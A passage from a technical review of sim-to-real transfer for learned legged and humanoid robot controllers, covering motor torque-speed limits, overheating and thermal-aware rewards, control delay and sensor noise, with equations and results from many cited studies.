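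At higher speeds still, even the simple envelope is too generous. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, worked with BlackPanther2, a 36.5 kg quadruped that ran at 13.2 m/s on a treadmill and 11.65 m/s outdoors. Robot motors generally run on three-phase alternating current. In such a motor, the torque-producing current induces a second voltage, $v_d$, at right angles to the voltage $v_q$ that drives it. The supply has to cover both:

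$$v_d^2 + v_q^2 \le V_{\max}^2$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest voltage the electronics can apply. The second voltage grows with both speed and current. If it were as large as the resistive voltage in the 48 V example at 300 rad/s, the available torque would fall from 9 to about 7.7 N·m.

Tao and colleagues trained policies with three motor models and tested them in MuJoCo under realistic motor limits. The top speed was 11.0 m/s after training with constant limits, 11.7 m/s with the simple envelope and 12.4 m/s with the tighter one. The policies trained with looser limits had learned to use torque that the motors could not supply, and near top speed the robot's body pitched back and forth. The team did not repeat this comparison on hardware, but they recorded motor torque and speed during the outdoor sprint. The hip motors, especially those of the hind legs, ran close to their limits, much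 as the simulation had predicted.

### Losses between the command and the joint

Even inside the envelope, a joint may receive less torque than the policy expects.

One cause is magnetic saturation. As the current rises, the motor's iron core approaches the strongest magnetisation it can hold, and each additional ampere adds less torque. Tao and colleagues fitted a correction to measurements of their motors:

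$$\tau_{\text{output}} = \tau_c\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{|\tau_c|}{\tau_m}\right)$$

$\tau_c$ is the commanded torque, $\tau_m$ the motor's maximum and $\alpha$ the fitted constant. With an $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a maximum of 20 N·m, a command for 10 N·m produces 9 N·m, and a command for 20 N·m produces only 16 N·m. Shin and colleagues compensated for the same effect on the robot by sending extra current.

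Gears and linkages can also tie joints together. On KAIST Hound the hip and knee drives form one unit, so turning the hip also turns part of the knee's gearbox. The knee motor's speed is

$$\omega_{\text{knee motor}} = G\,\omega_{\text{knee}} + \omega_{\text{hip}}$$

where $G$ is the knee's gear ratio. A simulator that looks only at the knee joint therefore gets the motor's speed wrong, and with it the available torque.

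*ZEST* (Sleiman, Li et al., 2026) tested what happens when a simulator ignores linkages. The Unitree G1 humanoid moves its waist and ankles through linkages, which change how much inertia the motors' spinning parts add at the joint. The team trained one set of policies with a model that included this effect and another with a model that left it out, and chose each set's PD constants from its own model. Both sets did about equally well in simulation. On the robot, the policies trained with the corrected model reliably performed a cartwheel, a table-tennis motion and a climb down from a box, while the others failed at all three. Linkages also make the torque limit depend on posture. On the ankle of Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid, constant limits were too low in many positions, so assuming a constant limit can understate the available torque as well as overstate it.

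Friction and gearbox losses take a further share. For Spot, Boston Dynamics' quadruped, Sleiman and colleagues combined these effects in one formula:

$$\tau_{\text{out}} = \eta\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{in}}}{1 + k|\tau_{\text{in}}|} - I\alpha\right) - K_c\tanh(s\omega) - K_v\omega$$

Here $\alpha$ is the joint's acceleration and $K_v$ is a friction constant, unlike in the earlier formulas. The fraction represents magnetic saturation, and $I\alpha$ is the torque that accelerates the rotor. The efficiency $\eta$ depends on whether the motor drives the joint or the joint drives the motor. The last two terms are friction, one nearly constant and one proportional to speed.

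Spot's motors also share a power budget. Its software adds up the power all the motors would need and reduces some of the torques if the total is too high, so a knee can lose torque because the other legs are drawing a lot of power. In *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran into several of these losses at once. Their early policies produced less torque on the robot than they expected, and the legs swung forward too slowly. The team adjusted the simulated friction and torque-speed limits until simulated runs resembled recorded ones, then trained a new policy, which raised Spot's top speed from 3.8 to 5.2 m/s. Its knees still swung too slowly, which the team attributes to the power budget missing from the simulator. Sleiman and colleagues later copied the budget's algorithm into training so that Spot could learn continuous backflips.

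### A humanoid whose motors missed their commands

The motors of HRP-5P, a 105 kg Japanese research humanoid, did not produce the commanded torques even during slow walking. *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (Singh, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes how the PD controller computes a torque, the software converts it into a current, and a second controller adjusts the motor's voltage to produce that current. The measured current often differed substantially from the requested one.

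Singh and colleagues suspect that back-EMF is the main reason, but they also list battery voltage, cable resistance, changing loads and poor tuning. Back-EMF alone need not cause such errors at low speed, because a well-tuned controller can raise the voltage and restore the current as long as the supply has voltage to spare.

The team imitated the errors in simulation by subtracting a torque proportional to joint speed:

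$$\tau_{\text{applied}} = \tau_{\text{PD}} - k\,\dot{q}$$

Every tenth of a second, the simulator drew a new $k$ between 5 and 40 for each joint. A joint turning at 2 rad/s therefore lost between 10 and 80 N·m of torque, and the policy couldn't learn one fixed correction. Some policies also received the torque applied at the previous step as an input. On the robot, the software calculated this torque from the measured motor current.

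| Policy | Torque errors in training | Measured torque as input | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | The feet hit each other as the swinging leg landed |
| B | Yes | No | The feet still hit each other, and the leg swung faster |
| C | Yes | Yes | Stable walking and turning, no collisions |

Training on a wide range of errors was not enough by itself, even though policy B had coped with the torque errors in simulation. The measured current made the difference between B and C because it let C react, at its next step, to the gap between requested and measured torque. It did not make the motors more accurate, as the gap at the knee looked similar under A and C.

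The contribution of the simulated back-EMF is harder to judge because the team did not report a fourth policy, trained with measured current but without torque errors, that would have isolated it. Requested and applied torque would have matched throughout that policy's training, so it probably wouldn't have learned to use the current signal. Singh and colleagues also describe the collisions without counting them.

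They also tried a more direct fix, retraining policy A with episodes that ended whenever the feet came within 20 cm of each other. This stopped the collisions on the robot but didn't fix their cause. The hip's torque became unstable during turns, and the joint made an audible noise. HRP-5P has no torque sensors at its joints, so the team could not train a network to imitate the motors, which other groups have done.

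### Too little torque or too much

When a motor falls short of its command, the main danger is a fall rather than damage to the motor. *Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.8-metre humanoid that ran 100 metres in 14 seconds. At the highest speed tested on hardware, its hip and knee motors worked at about 99% of their torque limits, which left almost no torque for recovering from a stumble. In simulation, the robot recovered from every push at 5.5 m/s, but at 6.5 m/s it recovered from only 56% of backward pushes and 72% of sideways ones. A robot can therefore stay within its motors' limits during an undisturbed run and still fall when pushed.

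The gait affects how much torque the motors have left. In *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026) found that a simulated G1's hip torque kept hitting its limit, and that training the running style on recordings of human sprinters reduced the problem.

Engineers can also keep the simulated limits well inside the real ones. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes measuring the torque-speed curve of each motor type on the Booster T1 humanoid and using the torque and speed at which the curve starts to fall as constant limits. For the 48 V motor, those limits would be 20 N·m and 80 rad/s. The simulated motor then never produces more torque than the real one can, but the policy also can't use the 14 N·m still available at 200 rad/s.

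A motor that delivers too much torque can damage itself or its gears, and this risk is greatest at low speed. A stationary motor produces no back-EMF, so the 48 V supply could push 240 A through the example motor and produce 24 N·m. Only the current limit in the electronics holds the torque to 20 N·m. Shin and colleagues explain that a motor's peak torque is a recommended value rather than a physical limit, and that exceeding it can burn out the windings. If engineers set the limit too high in both the simulator and the robot, the motor can burn out even though the two match.

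Some teams therefore give up performance to protect the robot. *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) capped the motors at 18 N·m, although they could produce 24.8 N·m. With the cap, a scripted jump reached 1.08 metres. Simulations with full torque, stiffer joints and looser filtering suggested 1.42 metres. In the maximum-height test, the team caught the robot in mid-air with a rope to protect the motors and gears from the landing.

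The motors in a limb can together draw too much current even when each is within its own limit. The badminton-playing quadruped in *Learning coordinated badminton skills for legged manipulators* (2025) has an arm powered through an 8 A fuse, so the team had to estimate the arm's total current from the torques and speeds of its motors.

The motor speed limit also needs a margin when a leg moves freely in the air. *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that turns its body in flight by swinging its legs. The legs could move extremely fast with no ground to push against, so the researchers trained this policy with a top motor speed below the manufacturer's figure.

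None of these limits protects the gears from loads that arrive through the foot. In early hardware tests of Kang and colleagues' hopper, impacts overloaded the gears and broke a sun gear, the central wheel of the gearbox. The torque-speed envelope restricts only the motor's output, so the team added a separate penalty for the load that each simulated impact sent through the joints.

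## Overheating: a limit that short training episodes do not show

A motor can stay inside its torque-speed envelope at every instant and still overheat, because its temperature depends on how hard it has worked over the past few minutes. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (Wan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing thermal model to the simulator. That addition alone solves only part of the problem, because most training episodes end before the temperature has changed noticeably.

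### Half a degree in an episode, twenty degrees in the end

Most of a motor's heat comes from current flowing through the resistance of its windings. This heat grows with the square of the current, and torque is roughly proportional to current, so doubling the torque roughly quadruples the heat. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) measured the relation on the Unitree Go2 quadruped in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*. By their figures, a hip or thigh motor produces about 49 W of heat when holding 10 N·m and about 60 W when holding 11 N·m.

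In the simplest thermal model, a motor gains heat from its windings and loses it to the air:

$$C\,\dot{T} = P - g\,(T - T_{\text{air}})$$

$C$ is the motor's heat capacity, $P$ is the heating power, and $g$ is the power the motor loses for each degree it is above the air temperature. The motor stops warming when it loses heat as fast as it is heated, at a temperature of $T_{\text{air}} + P/g$.

A Go2 motor has a heat capacity of about 421 joules per degree. An extra 10 W supplies 200 joules in 20 seconds, which warms the motor by about half a degree. Ségas and colleagues calculate that the same 10 W raises its final temperature by roughly twenty degrees. This corresponds to a $g$ of 0.5 W per degree, for which the simple model gives the following:

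| Time with 10 W of extra heating | Extra warming |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.5 °C |
| 5 minutes | 6 °C |
| 14 minutes | 13 °C |
| 1 hour | 20 °C |

The Go2 shuts down when any of its twelve motors reaches about 86 °C. In a 20-second episode that starts with cold motors, a gait that would eventually pass this limit looks much like one that would never reach it. The usual penalties on torque or energy favour cooler gaits, but they are summed over all the joints, so a policy can reduce the total while one knee still overheats.

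An unloaded Go2 running Unitree's own controller shut down from overheating after about two hours of walking at 1 m/s in a 27 °C room, with charge left in its battery. With a learned policy and 5 kg on its back, it lasted 19 minutes.

### Predicting final temperatures from one gait cycle

Ségas and colleagues train the policy on the temperatures that its current gait would eventually produce. To predict them, they model the robot as a network of 13 nodes, one for each motor and one for the body. Each motor gains heat from winding current, friction and idle electronics, and exchanges heat with the air, the body and neighbouring motors. Among the motors, this exchange is strongest between each knee motor and the thigh motor beside it. Walking faster improves the cooling, though less for the rear legs, which move in the wake of the front ones.

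The team fitted the network to two runs of more than four hours each on a single robot. Temperatures alone can't determine the constants, because doubling every heat source, heat capacity and heat flow leaves the predicted temperatures unchanged. The researchers therefore measured electrical power first. Without this step, the fit put the robot's idle power at 18 W instead of the measured 44 W. On 21 further runs, which included a second robot and loads of up to 10 kg, the full model's average error was below 1 °C.

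Once the motors have reached their final temperatures, nothing in the network changes any more. Setting all the rates of change to zero leaves 13 linear equations:

$$A\,T_{\text{final}} = b$$

Here $b$ contains the heat sources, which the simulator computes from squared torques and joint speeds averaged over about one second. $A$ describes how easily heat flows between the nodes and into the air. It also corrects for the higher resistance of warm copper, which makes a motor at 80 °C produce about 22% more winding heat than one at 25 °C for the same torque. Solving the equations takes microseconds, so the simulator can do it at every step for every copy of the robot. A change of gait alters the prediction within one gait cycle, although the real motor would take about an hour to show the full effect.

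The reward then penalises the hottest predicted joints. Each final temperature becomes a score $s_i$, which is 0 at or below 40 °C and 1 at 80 °C, and the penalty is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12} s_i^{20}\right)^{1/20}$$

The high exponent makes this expression close to the maximum of the motors' scores. If one motor is heading for 80 °C and the other eleven for 40 °C, the expression equals 0.88. If all twelve are heading for 43.3 °C, the average score is the same, but the expression equals only 0.08. The team computed the cooling from the commanded speed instead of the actual speed, so that a policy could not lower its predicted temperatures by walking faster than commanded.

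In simulation, with a 5 kg load and air at 30 °C, the predicted temperature of the hottest motor averaged 131 °C under the ordinary policy and 72 °C under the thermal one. Under a third policy, trained with the largest plain torque penalty that still let it learn to walk on every terrain, it reached 80 °C. The torque penalty therefore achieves much of the improvement without a thermal model, but leaves a smaller margin below the shutdown temperature.

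On the robot, Ségas and colleagues compared the thermal policy only with the ordinary one. Carrying 5 kg at 1 m/s, the ordinary policy covered 1.1 km before a thermal shutdown at 19 minutes. The thermal policy walked 10 km in 174 minutes, until the battery was empty, and its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the limit. The room was 4 °C warmer during the thermal policy's run, so room temperature doesn't explain its advantage. The thermal policy also drew 142 W, compared with 244 W for the ordinary one. The ordinary policy crouched, while the thermal one stood upright. Standing upright brings the line of the foot's push closer to the knee, which reduces the torque the knee needs.

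The team also sent the unloaded robot around a factory circuit with a steep staircase, a ramp and sharp turns. With the ordinary policy, the robot overheated after 25 laps in 111 minutes. With the thermal policy, it completed 47 laps in 193 minutes on one battery, and its hottest motor peaked at 64 °C.

The final temperatures estimated from the real robot's torques and speeds were 0.8 °C higher than in simulation when the robot carried no load and 4.6 °C higher when it carried 5 kg. The 14 °C margin covered the difference, but a policy tuned to finish just under the limit in simulation could have overheated the real robot.

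### Policies that observe motor temperature

Other teams give the policy the motor temperatures as inputs, so that it can change its behaviour as the robot warms up. In *Olaf*, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) did this for a walking robot modelled on Disney's snowman. Small motors in the robot's slim, costume-covered neck hold up its heavy head. When the robot looked upward and turned its head from side to side under an ordinary policy, one neck motor reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the researchers stopped the test to prevent damage.

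They added the simple one-motor model to the simulator and penalised any breach of this condition:

$$\dot{T} \le \gamma\,(T_{\max} - T)$$

This is a control barrier function condition, a rule that tightens as the system approaches a limit. For Olaf, $T_{\max}$ is 80 °C and $\gamma$ is 0.312 per second, so a motor at 70 °C may warm by up to 3.1 °C per second. At 78 °C it may warm by only 0.6 °C per second, and above 80 °C it must cool. The reward therefore responds to the heating rate, which changes immediately with torque.

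With this reward, the robot repeated the motion for an hour and the neck motor settled at 77.3 °C. Near the limit, the policy moved the head closer to horizontal, which took more torque at first but less afterwards. Olaf is an easier case for training than the Go2 because its neck motor has a time constant of only about 26 seconds in the fitted model.

Qian and colleagues applied the same kind of reward to all twelve motors of the Unitree A1, using a thermal model of the whole robot. Training episodes lasted only 20 seconds, so many episodes started with motors already near or above the 60 °C limit. The robot had overheated after seven minutes under the ordinary policy. Under the new one, it walked with 3 kg on its back for about 27 minutes, until its battery ran out, and every motor stayed below 60 °C. In simulation, the new policy also kept the body higher and used less joint torque to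 support the robot.

### Cautious even when cool

Policies of this kind can make a robot walk cautiously even when its motors are cool. Qian and colleagues report this about their own policy and warn that it limits the robot on stairs and steep slopes. Wan and colleagues argue that a single network struggles to learn both an agile gait and a heat-saving one, so a heavy temperature penalty pushes it towards the heat-saving gait. Ségas and colleagues instead attribute the caution to how little the temperature changes within an episode, which means the policy has to learn the effect of temperature by comparing episodes that started at different temperatures.

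Wan and colleagues split the task between two networks. They first train a walking policy without regard to heat, then freeze its weights. A second network, called a residual policy, takes the temperatures as input and adds corrections to the first one's joint targets. The reward penalises large corrections, and its penalty for further heating rises steeply above about 50 °C, so the second network should do little while the robot is cool.

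In simulation, the combined policy crossed stairs and slopes about as well as the ordinary one when the motors started at 30 °C. When they started at 58 °C, it reduced the share of runs that overheated from about 70% to under 10%, but the robot strayed from its path in about 70% of runs on stairs and 45% of runs on slopes. In a narrow stairwell, straying from the path to avoid overheating could cause a collision.

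The team then walked a real A1 with a 3 kg load along a 650-metre outdoor route with slopes, cobblestones and stairs. The ordinary policy overheated a motor after about 5 minutes, less than halfway along. The combined policy finished in about 13 minutes. A single-network thermal policy lost its balance going down stairs, but the team had trained its heat-saving behaviour on nearly flat ground because it had learned to stand still when trained on rough terrain. The combined policy's motors stayed below 50 °C throughout, so the outdoor run did not test the hot conditions that caused the straying in simulation.

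Ségas and colleagues avoid the problem differently. Their policy can't observe temperature, so it uses the same heat-saving gait whether the robot is hot or cold. They argue that this gait reduces performance only slightly. In simulation, its speed error on stairs was 18 to 19% (0.02 to 0.03 m/s) larger than the ordinary policy's, and on uphill slopes it ended closer to its target position. But the policy can't respond to an unusually hot day. The 14 °C margin came from a room at 26 °C, and a room at around 40 °C would probably use it up. The team plans to add a governor that lowers the commanded speed when the model predicts overheating.

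| Robot and test | Load | Ordinary policy | Policy trained to limit heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, flat floor, 22 and 26 °C | 5 kg | Shutdown at 19 min | Battery empty at 174 min |
| Go2, factory circuit, 23 and 25 °C | None | Shutdown at 111 min | Battery empty at 193 min |
| A1, flat ground outdoors | 3 kg | Overheated at 7 min | Battery empty at about 27 min |
| A1, 650 m mixed route outdoors | 3 kg | Overheated at about 5 min | Finished at about 13 min |
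| Olaf, moving its head | Heavy head, costume | 100 °C within 40 s | 77.3 °C after 1 hour |

The rows cannot be used to rank the methods, because the robots, loads, terrain and air temperatures differ. One of the two A1 tests ended when the battery was empty, and the other when the route was complete. Qian and colleagues could not start both of their runs at the same motor temperature. The gains are large enough that such differences probably do not explain them entirely, but choosing between the methods would require testing them all on one robot.

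### Heat that builds up in seconds

At high torque, a motor can overheat before its housing has warmed much. *RAIPAL* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid arm whose upper-arm motors can hold 56 N·m for 30 minutes but 180 N·m for only 26 seconds. The higher torque produces about ten times as much heat but cuts the permitted time by a factor of about 70, because under the lighter load heat has time to spread from the windings into the housing and the arm.

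Short episodes can show this kind of overheating if the simulator models it. Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, trained a humanoid to swing along monkey bars, which keeps its shoulders and elbows near their torque limits. They gave each of these joints a simulated heat counter, $I$, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\dot{I} = \frac{\rho}{1\ \text{s}} - \frac{I}{5\ \text{s}}$$

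where $\rho$ is the torque as a fraction of 40 N·m. Full torque fills the counter in 1.1 seconds and 30% torque in 5.5 seconds, while anything below 20% never fills it. The team estimated the two time constants from failures on the real robot and penalised the policy when an arm joint's counter passed 0.8. The robot completed 14 of 15 trials, though without a comparison that isolates the effect of the counter.

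Inami and colleagues' racing humanoid, a Unitree G1, had trouble with both fast and slow heating. Before they addressed the problem, its firmware shut down the overheated motors after about 50 metres of running, and the robot fell. The team left temperature out of the policy's inputs and reward because motor heating is hard to simulate. Instead, they penalised squared torque at the hip, and also at other leg joints so that the load didn't move there. They also simulated motors that weaken as they heat up, but assumed the size of this effect instead of measuring it.

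For the races, they fitted heat-dissipation plates and added software that monitored the motor drivers, the electronics that switch current to the motors. When the hottest driver passed 120 °C, the software lowered the speed cap towards 2 m/s over four seconds. It would command a stop at 127 °C, just below the 130 °C at which the firmware would cut the motors.

In the 100 metres, with a speed cap of 5.6 m/s, the hottest driver went from 52 to 120 °C in 22 seconds. The software began to slow the robot, and the temperature peaked at 123 °C. In the 1,500 metres, with a cap of 4 m/s, the hottest driver took almost eight minutes to go from 53 to 119 °C, so the software never slowed the robot. The robot finished both races, but the team did not test the torque penalty, the plates and the speed caps separately.

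Another robot at the same games, Tien Kung Omni, won a 400-metre final with its hands held near its face. Its developers had designed a human-style arm swing, but training produced this posture instead. In *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026), one of them told Global Times that swinging the arms fast can overheat the shoulders, and that the new posture kept the load on the shoulders low. The developer gave this explanation after the race, without temperature measurements to support it.

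Better cooling raises the limit. The humanoid that ran the Beijing half marathon in 50 minutes and 26 seconds in April 2026 had liquid-cooled motors, according to Scientific American (2026). Ségas and colleagues note that such systems add weight, cost and power consumption.

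## Delay and noisy sensing as causes of shaking and instability

A cool motor with spare torque can still exceed its limits if the controller acts on old or inaccurate readings. The controller then corrects errors that have already changed, and the joint may start to shake. Many simulators do not reproduce this problem because their readings arrive instantly unless someone programs a delay.

### Where the delay comes from

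The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines latency as the time from a sensor's measurement until the resulting command takes effect. During that time, the signal passes through the software that estimates the robot's state, the policy network, a communication link and the motor's electronics. When these stages run one after another, their delays add up (see the survey *Physical AI*, 2026).

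Several teams have measured individual stages. *SLIM* (2025) gives figures for a Unitree Go1 quadruped with an arm on its back. Imai, Zhang and colleagues timed the policy network on a Unitree A1 in *Vision-Guided Quadrupedal Locomotion in the Wild with Multi-Modal Delay Randomization* (2021). Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus measured the servos of the Mini Pupper 2, a $300 quadruped, in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026).

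| Stage | Delay | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Joint sensor | About 3 ms | *SLIM* |
| Camera | 30–40 ms | *SLIM* |
| Policy network, body readings only | 4 ms | Imai and colleagues |
| Policy network, with depth images | 40 ms | Imai and colleagues |
| Link to the robot, cable | 0.2 ms | *SLIM* |
| Link to the robot, Wi-Fi | About 5 ms, with spikes to 100 ms | *SLIM* |
| Low-cost servo | 76 ms | Weddington and colleagues |

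The motors of expensive research robots respond in under 5 ms, according to Weddington and colleagues.

Most simulators leave out the network's computing time. The physics engine waits for the policy's command before advancing, so even a slow network seems to react at once. *Homeward* (2026), a study of simulated manipulation, removed this advantage by giving policies camera images and joint readings that were 0.25 seconds old. Success rates fell by 15 to 48 percentage points. These policies plan a short stretch of motion at a time, and they repeated motion the robot had already made because they were planning from an outdated state.

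### Why an old reading feeds an oscillation

Suppose the stiffness and damping terms of the PD formula both use readings that are $T$ seconds old. If $T$ is short, the old angle is roughly the current angle minus $T$ times the joint's speed, so the stiffness term becomes

$$K_p\,\big(q^{*} - q(t-T)\big) \approx K_p\,(q^{*} - q) + K_p T\,\dot{q}$$

The extra torque from the delay, $K_p T \dot{q}$, pushes the joint in the direction it is already moving, which adds energy to every swing. Damping removes energy in proportion to $K_d$. Once $K_p T$ exceeds $K_d$, the swings grow until the motor reaches its torque limit or the joint hits its end stop. With a stiffness $K_p$ of 40 N·m per radian and a damping $K_d$ of 0.5 N·m per rad/s, the swings start to grow at a delay $T$ of about 12.5 ms (0.5 / 40 seconds).

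Control engineers calculate the threshold more exactly as the delay margin, the longest constant delay that the loop can take before it becomes unstable:

$$T_{\max} = \frac{\varphi_m}{\omega_c}$$

A small wobble added to the angle reading makes the PD controller apply a torque that wobbles the joint itself. The joint's wobble is larger than the reading's at low frequencies and smaller at high frequencies, because the joint's inertia resists fast motion. The two wobbles are the same size at the crossover frequency, $\omega_c$. Damping makes the joint's wobble run slightly ahead of the reading's, and the angle between them at that frequency is the phase margin, $\varphi_m$. A delay reduces this lead. When the lead reaches zero, the wobble continues indefinitely, and any further delay makes it grow.

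For a joint with inertia $J$ and no friction, the two quantities follow from

$$J\omega_c^2 = \sqrt{K_p^2 + (K_d\,\omega_c)^2}, \qquad \varphi_m = \arctan\frac{K_d\,\omega_c}{K_p}$$

An inertia of 0.05 kg·m² with the constants above gives a crossover frequency of 29.2 rad/s and a phase margin of 0.35 radians. The delay margin is 0.35 / 29.2 seconds, or 12 ms. Other constants give the following:

| Stiffness (N·m/rad) | Damping (N·m per rad/s) | Crossover frequency | Phase margin | Delay margin |
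|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 29 rad/s | 20° | 12 ms |
| 160 | 0.5 | 57 rad/s | 10° | 3 ms |
| 160 | 2 | 64 rad/s | 39° | 11 ms |
| 40 | 2 | 44 rad/s | 66° | 26 ms |
| 40 | 10 | 200 rad/s | 89° | 8 ms |

Quadrupling the stiffness cuts the margin to a quarter. More damping lengthens the margin at first, but too much shortens it again, because the damping torque also arrives late and at high frequencies pushes the wrong way. Friction in a real joint would lengthen all these margins somewhat.

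The example puts the whole delay inside the PD loop. On many robots that loop runs close to the motor, and the longer delays from cameras and networks affect the slower loop, in which the policy reads the robot's state and updates the joint targets. Old readings can amplify oscillations in that loop too. But a neural network has no fixed stiffness or damping to put into the formula, so engineers usually find how much delay a policy can tolerate by adding delay until the policy fails.

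### How much delay policies tolerate on real robots

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a real arm moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 ms, even though training had included no random delay. The arm's policy chose a new action ten times a second. When the researchers raised the network's share of the delay from 5 to 60 ms, the arm jittered noticeably and performed much worse.

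*Reference Free Platform Adaptive Locomotion for Quadrupedal Robots* (2025) describes a policy that moved the legged robot ANYmal C smoothly in simulation but extremely aggressively on hardware, with the same stiffness and damping in both. After the team added latency to the training, the robot walked much as it did in simulation. The team did not publish torques from the failed attempt, so it is unclear how close it came to damaging the robot. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) describes a drone that turns into a wheeled vehicle. Its policy did not transfer to hardware until training included both a 20 ms observation delay and a motor model, so the contribution of each is unclear.

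How much a delay matters also depends on the gait. In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained two policies for the Unitree Go2 under the same limits on torque, joint speed, joint acceleration, tilt and the rate of change of commands. They also penalized one policy for mechanical power. Each policy exceeded its most frequently broken limit on fewer than 1% of time steps, both in simulation and on the real robot on a flat floor.

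On courses of platforms and ramps, the policy without the power penalty exceeded a limit on 14 to 16% of steps and failed in 7 of 10 runs. The policy with the penalty exceeded a limit on about 1% of steps and failed in 1 of 10 runs.

Kordos and colleagues suspect timing errors. The policy without the power penalty had learned a bounding gait with all four feet off the ground 22 to 26% of the time, while the policy with the penalty always kept at least one foot down. Adding a 20 ms delay in simulation raised the bounding policy's speed error from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s and the other's from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the test measured speed errors rather than limit violations, and bounding also produces harder landings, which could overload the joints without any delay.

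### SONIC-K1: a humanoid whose legs shook

In *SONIC-K1*, Kolesnichenko, Cardenas and Kim (2026) trained the Booster K1, a small humanoid with 22 joints, to copy recorded human movements. The policy successfully followed 97.4% of 1,985 new motion clips in MuJoCo, a simulator they had not used for training, but the physical robot later shook.

On the real K1, hanging from a safety belt, calm movements and squats went smoothly, but the legs shook during steps and turns. The team identified two differences between training and the robot. Training had no delay between a command and its effect, and it allowed the legs far more torque than the manufacturer's deployment limits:

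| Joint | Limit in training | Limit on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Hip pitch | 68 N·m | 30 N·m |
| Hip roll | 76 N·m | 35 N·m |
| Hip yaw | 38 N·m | 20 N·m |
| Knee | 112 N·m | 40 N·m |
| Ankle | 38 N·m | 20 N·m |

The team had already tested the policy's robustness on 200 simulated clips per condition. At least 98% of runs ended without a fall when the team applied the robot's torque limits, weakened the motors to 70%, added a 2 kg load, tripled the sensor noise or changed the PD constants by up to 40%. Delay had a much larger effect. Increasing it from 20 ms to 40 ms cut success from 98.5% to 56.0%.

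These results suggest that delay is the more likely cause, since lower torque limits alone did almost no harm in simulation. Delay and torque limits could still combine on the robot, because a leg already at its torque limit cannot push harder to correct a late step. The size of the drop also depends on the test. On the full set of clips, with a different success rule and with torque limits and sensor noise added, the same policy succeeded in 76.7% of cases at 40 ms of delay.

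Kolesnichenko and colleagues first tried raising the damping constant, which helped in simulation but made the robot worse. Further training on a single clip that had failed didn't help either. They then continued the original training for about nine hours on one graphics card, with four changes:

- The simulated hips, knees and ankles had the robot's real torque limits.
- In each episode, joint commands arrived late by a random 0 to 40 ms.
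- The PD constants varied by up to 10% between episodes.
- The reward penalised a leg joint whenever the PD controller asked for more than 90% of its torque limit.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no delay: success | 97.5% | 97.4% |
| Simulation, robot's limits and 20 ms delay: success | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| Simulation, robot's limits and 40 ms delay: success | 76.7% | 96.6% |
| Real lunge: control ticks at a torque cap | 8.1% | 1.1% |
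| Real lunge: leg jitter | 0.60° | 0.37° |
| Real lunge: share of leg-joint motion above 4 Hz | 29% | 10% |

Robustness to delay cost a little accuracy. Without delay, the average position error in simulation rose from 15.4 to 17.1 mm.

After the extra training, the robot walked, turned and lunged without the earlier shaking. But the team tested all four changes only together, so it's unclear how much of the improvement on hardware came from the delay training. The reward penalty discourages high torque directly and could account for much of the fall from 8.1% to 1.1%. The hardware measurements come from only three clips, with one run of each policy per clip, and the lunge comparison covers just 7.1 seconds. If the robot logged one control tick per policy step, the reduction is from about 29 ticks to 4. The logs also come from a slightly earlier version of the retrained policy than the one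 the team released.

### Noise, drift and faulty maps

Inaccurate readings can shake a joint even when they arrive on time. Many robots calculate a joint's speed from the difference between two successive angle readings. If each reading has a random error of size $\sigma_q$ and the readings are $\Delta t$ apart, the error in the speed is

$$\sigma_{\dot{q}} = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_q}{\Delta t}$$

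An angle error of 0.001 rad at 1,000 readings a second becomes a speed error of 1.4 rad/s. The damping term multiplies this error by $K_d$, producing a random torque of 0.7 N·m when $K_d$ is 0.5 and 2.8 N·m when it is 2. This may be why more damping made the K1 worse, though the team did not investigate.

A low-pass filter removes high-frequency noise but adds delay. In *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping*, Atanassov, Ding and colleagues (2024) smoothed a Go1's joint commands with a filter with a 5 Hz cutoff. A simple filter with that cutoff delays slow changes by about 32 ms. The policy can learn to allow for this delay only if the simulator includes an equivalent filter, so *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends matching the filter's cutoff, order, sample rate and place in the signal path.

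On very cheap hardware, a policy may do better without joint readings at all. The Mini Pupper's servos report only their position, with an error of about 0.1 rad. At 25 readings a second, the formula predicts a speed error of 3.6 rad/s, and Weddington and colleagues measured 3.17. They also added increasing amounts of noise to the joint readings of a simulated robot. Once the error exceeded about 0.2, the noisy readings distorted the gait more than having no readings did. The servos' speed error was far above that threshold, though their position error was below it.

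The team therefore replaced the joint readings with predictions from small networks that imitate each servo. The policy received real measurements only of the body's rotation and tilt. The policy used an LSTM, a type of network with memory, and had learned to produce a stepping rhythm that didn't depend on joint feedback. The robot walked in every commanded direction, though it curved slightly to the right when walking forward. The drawback is that a policy without joint readings can't detect a stuck leg.

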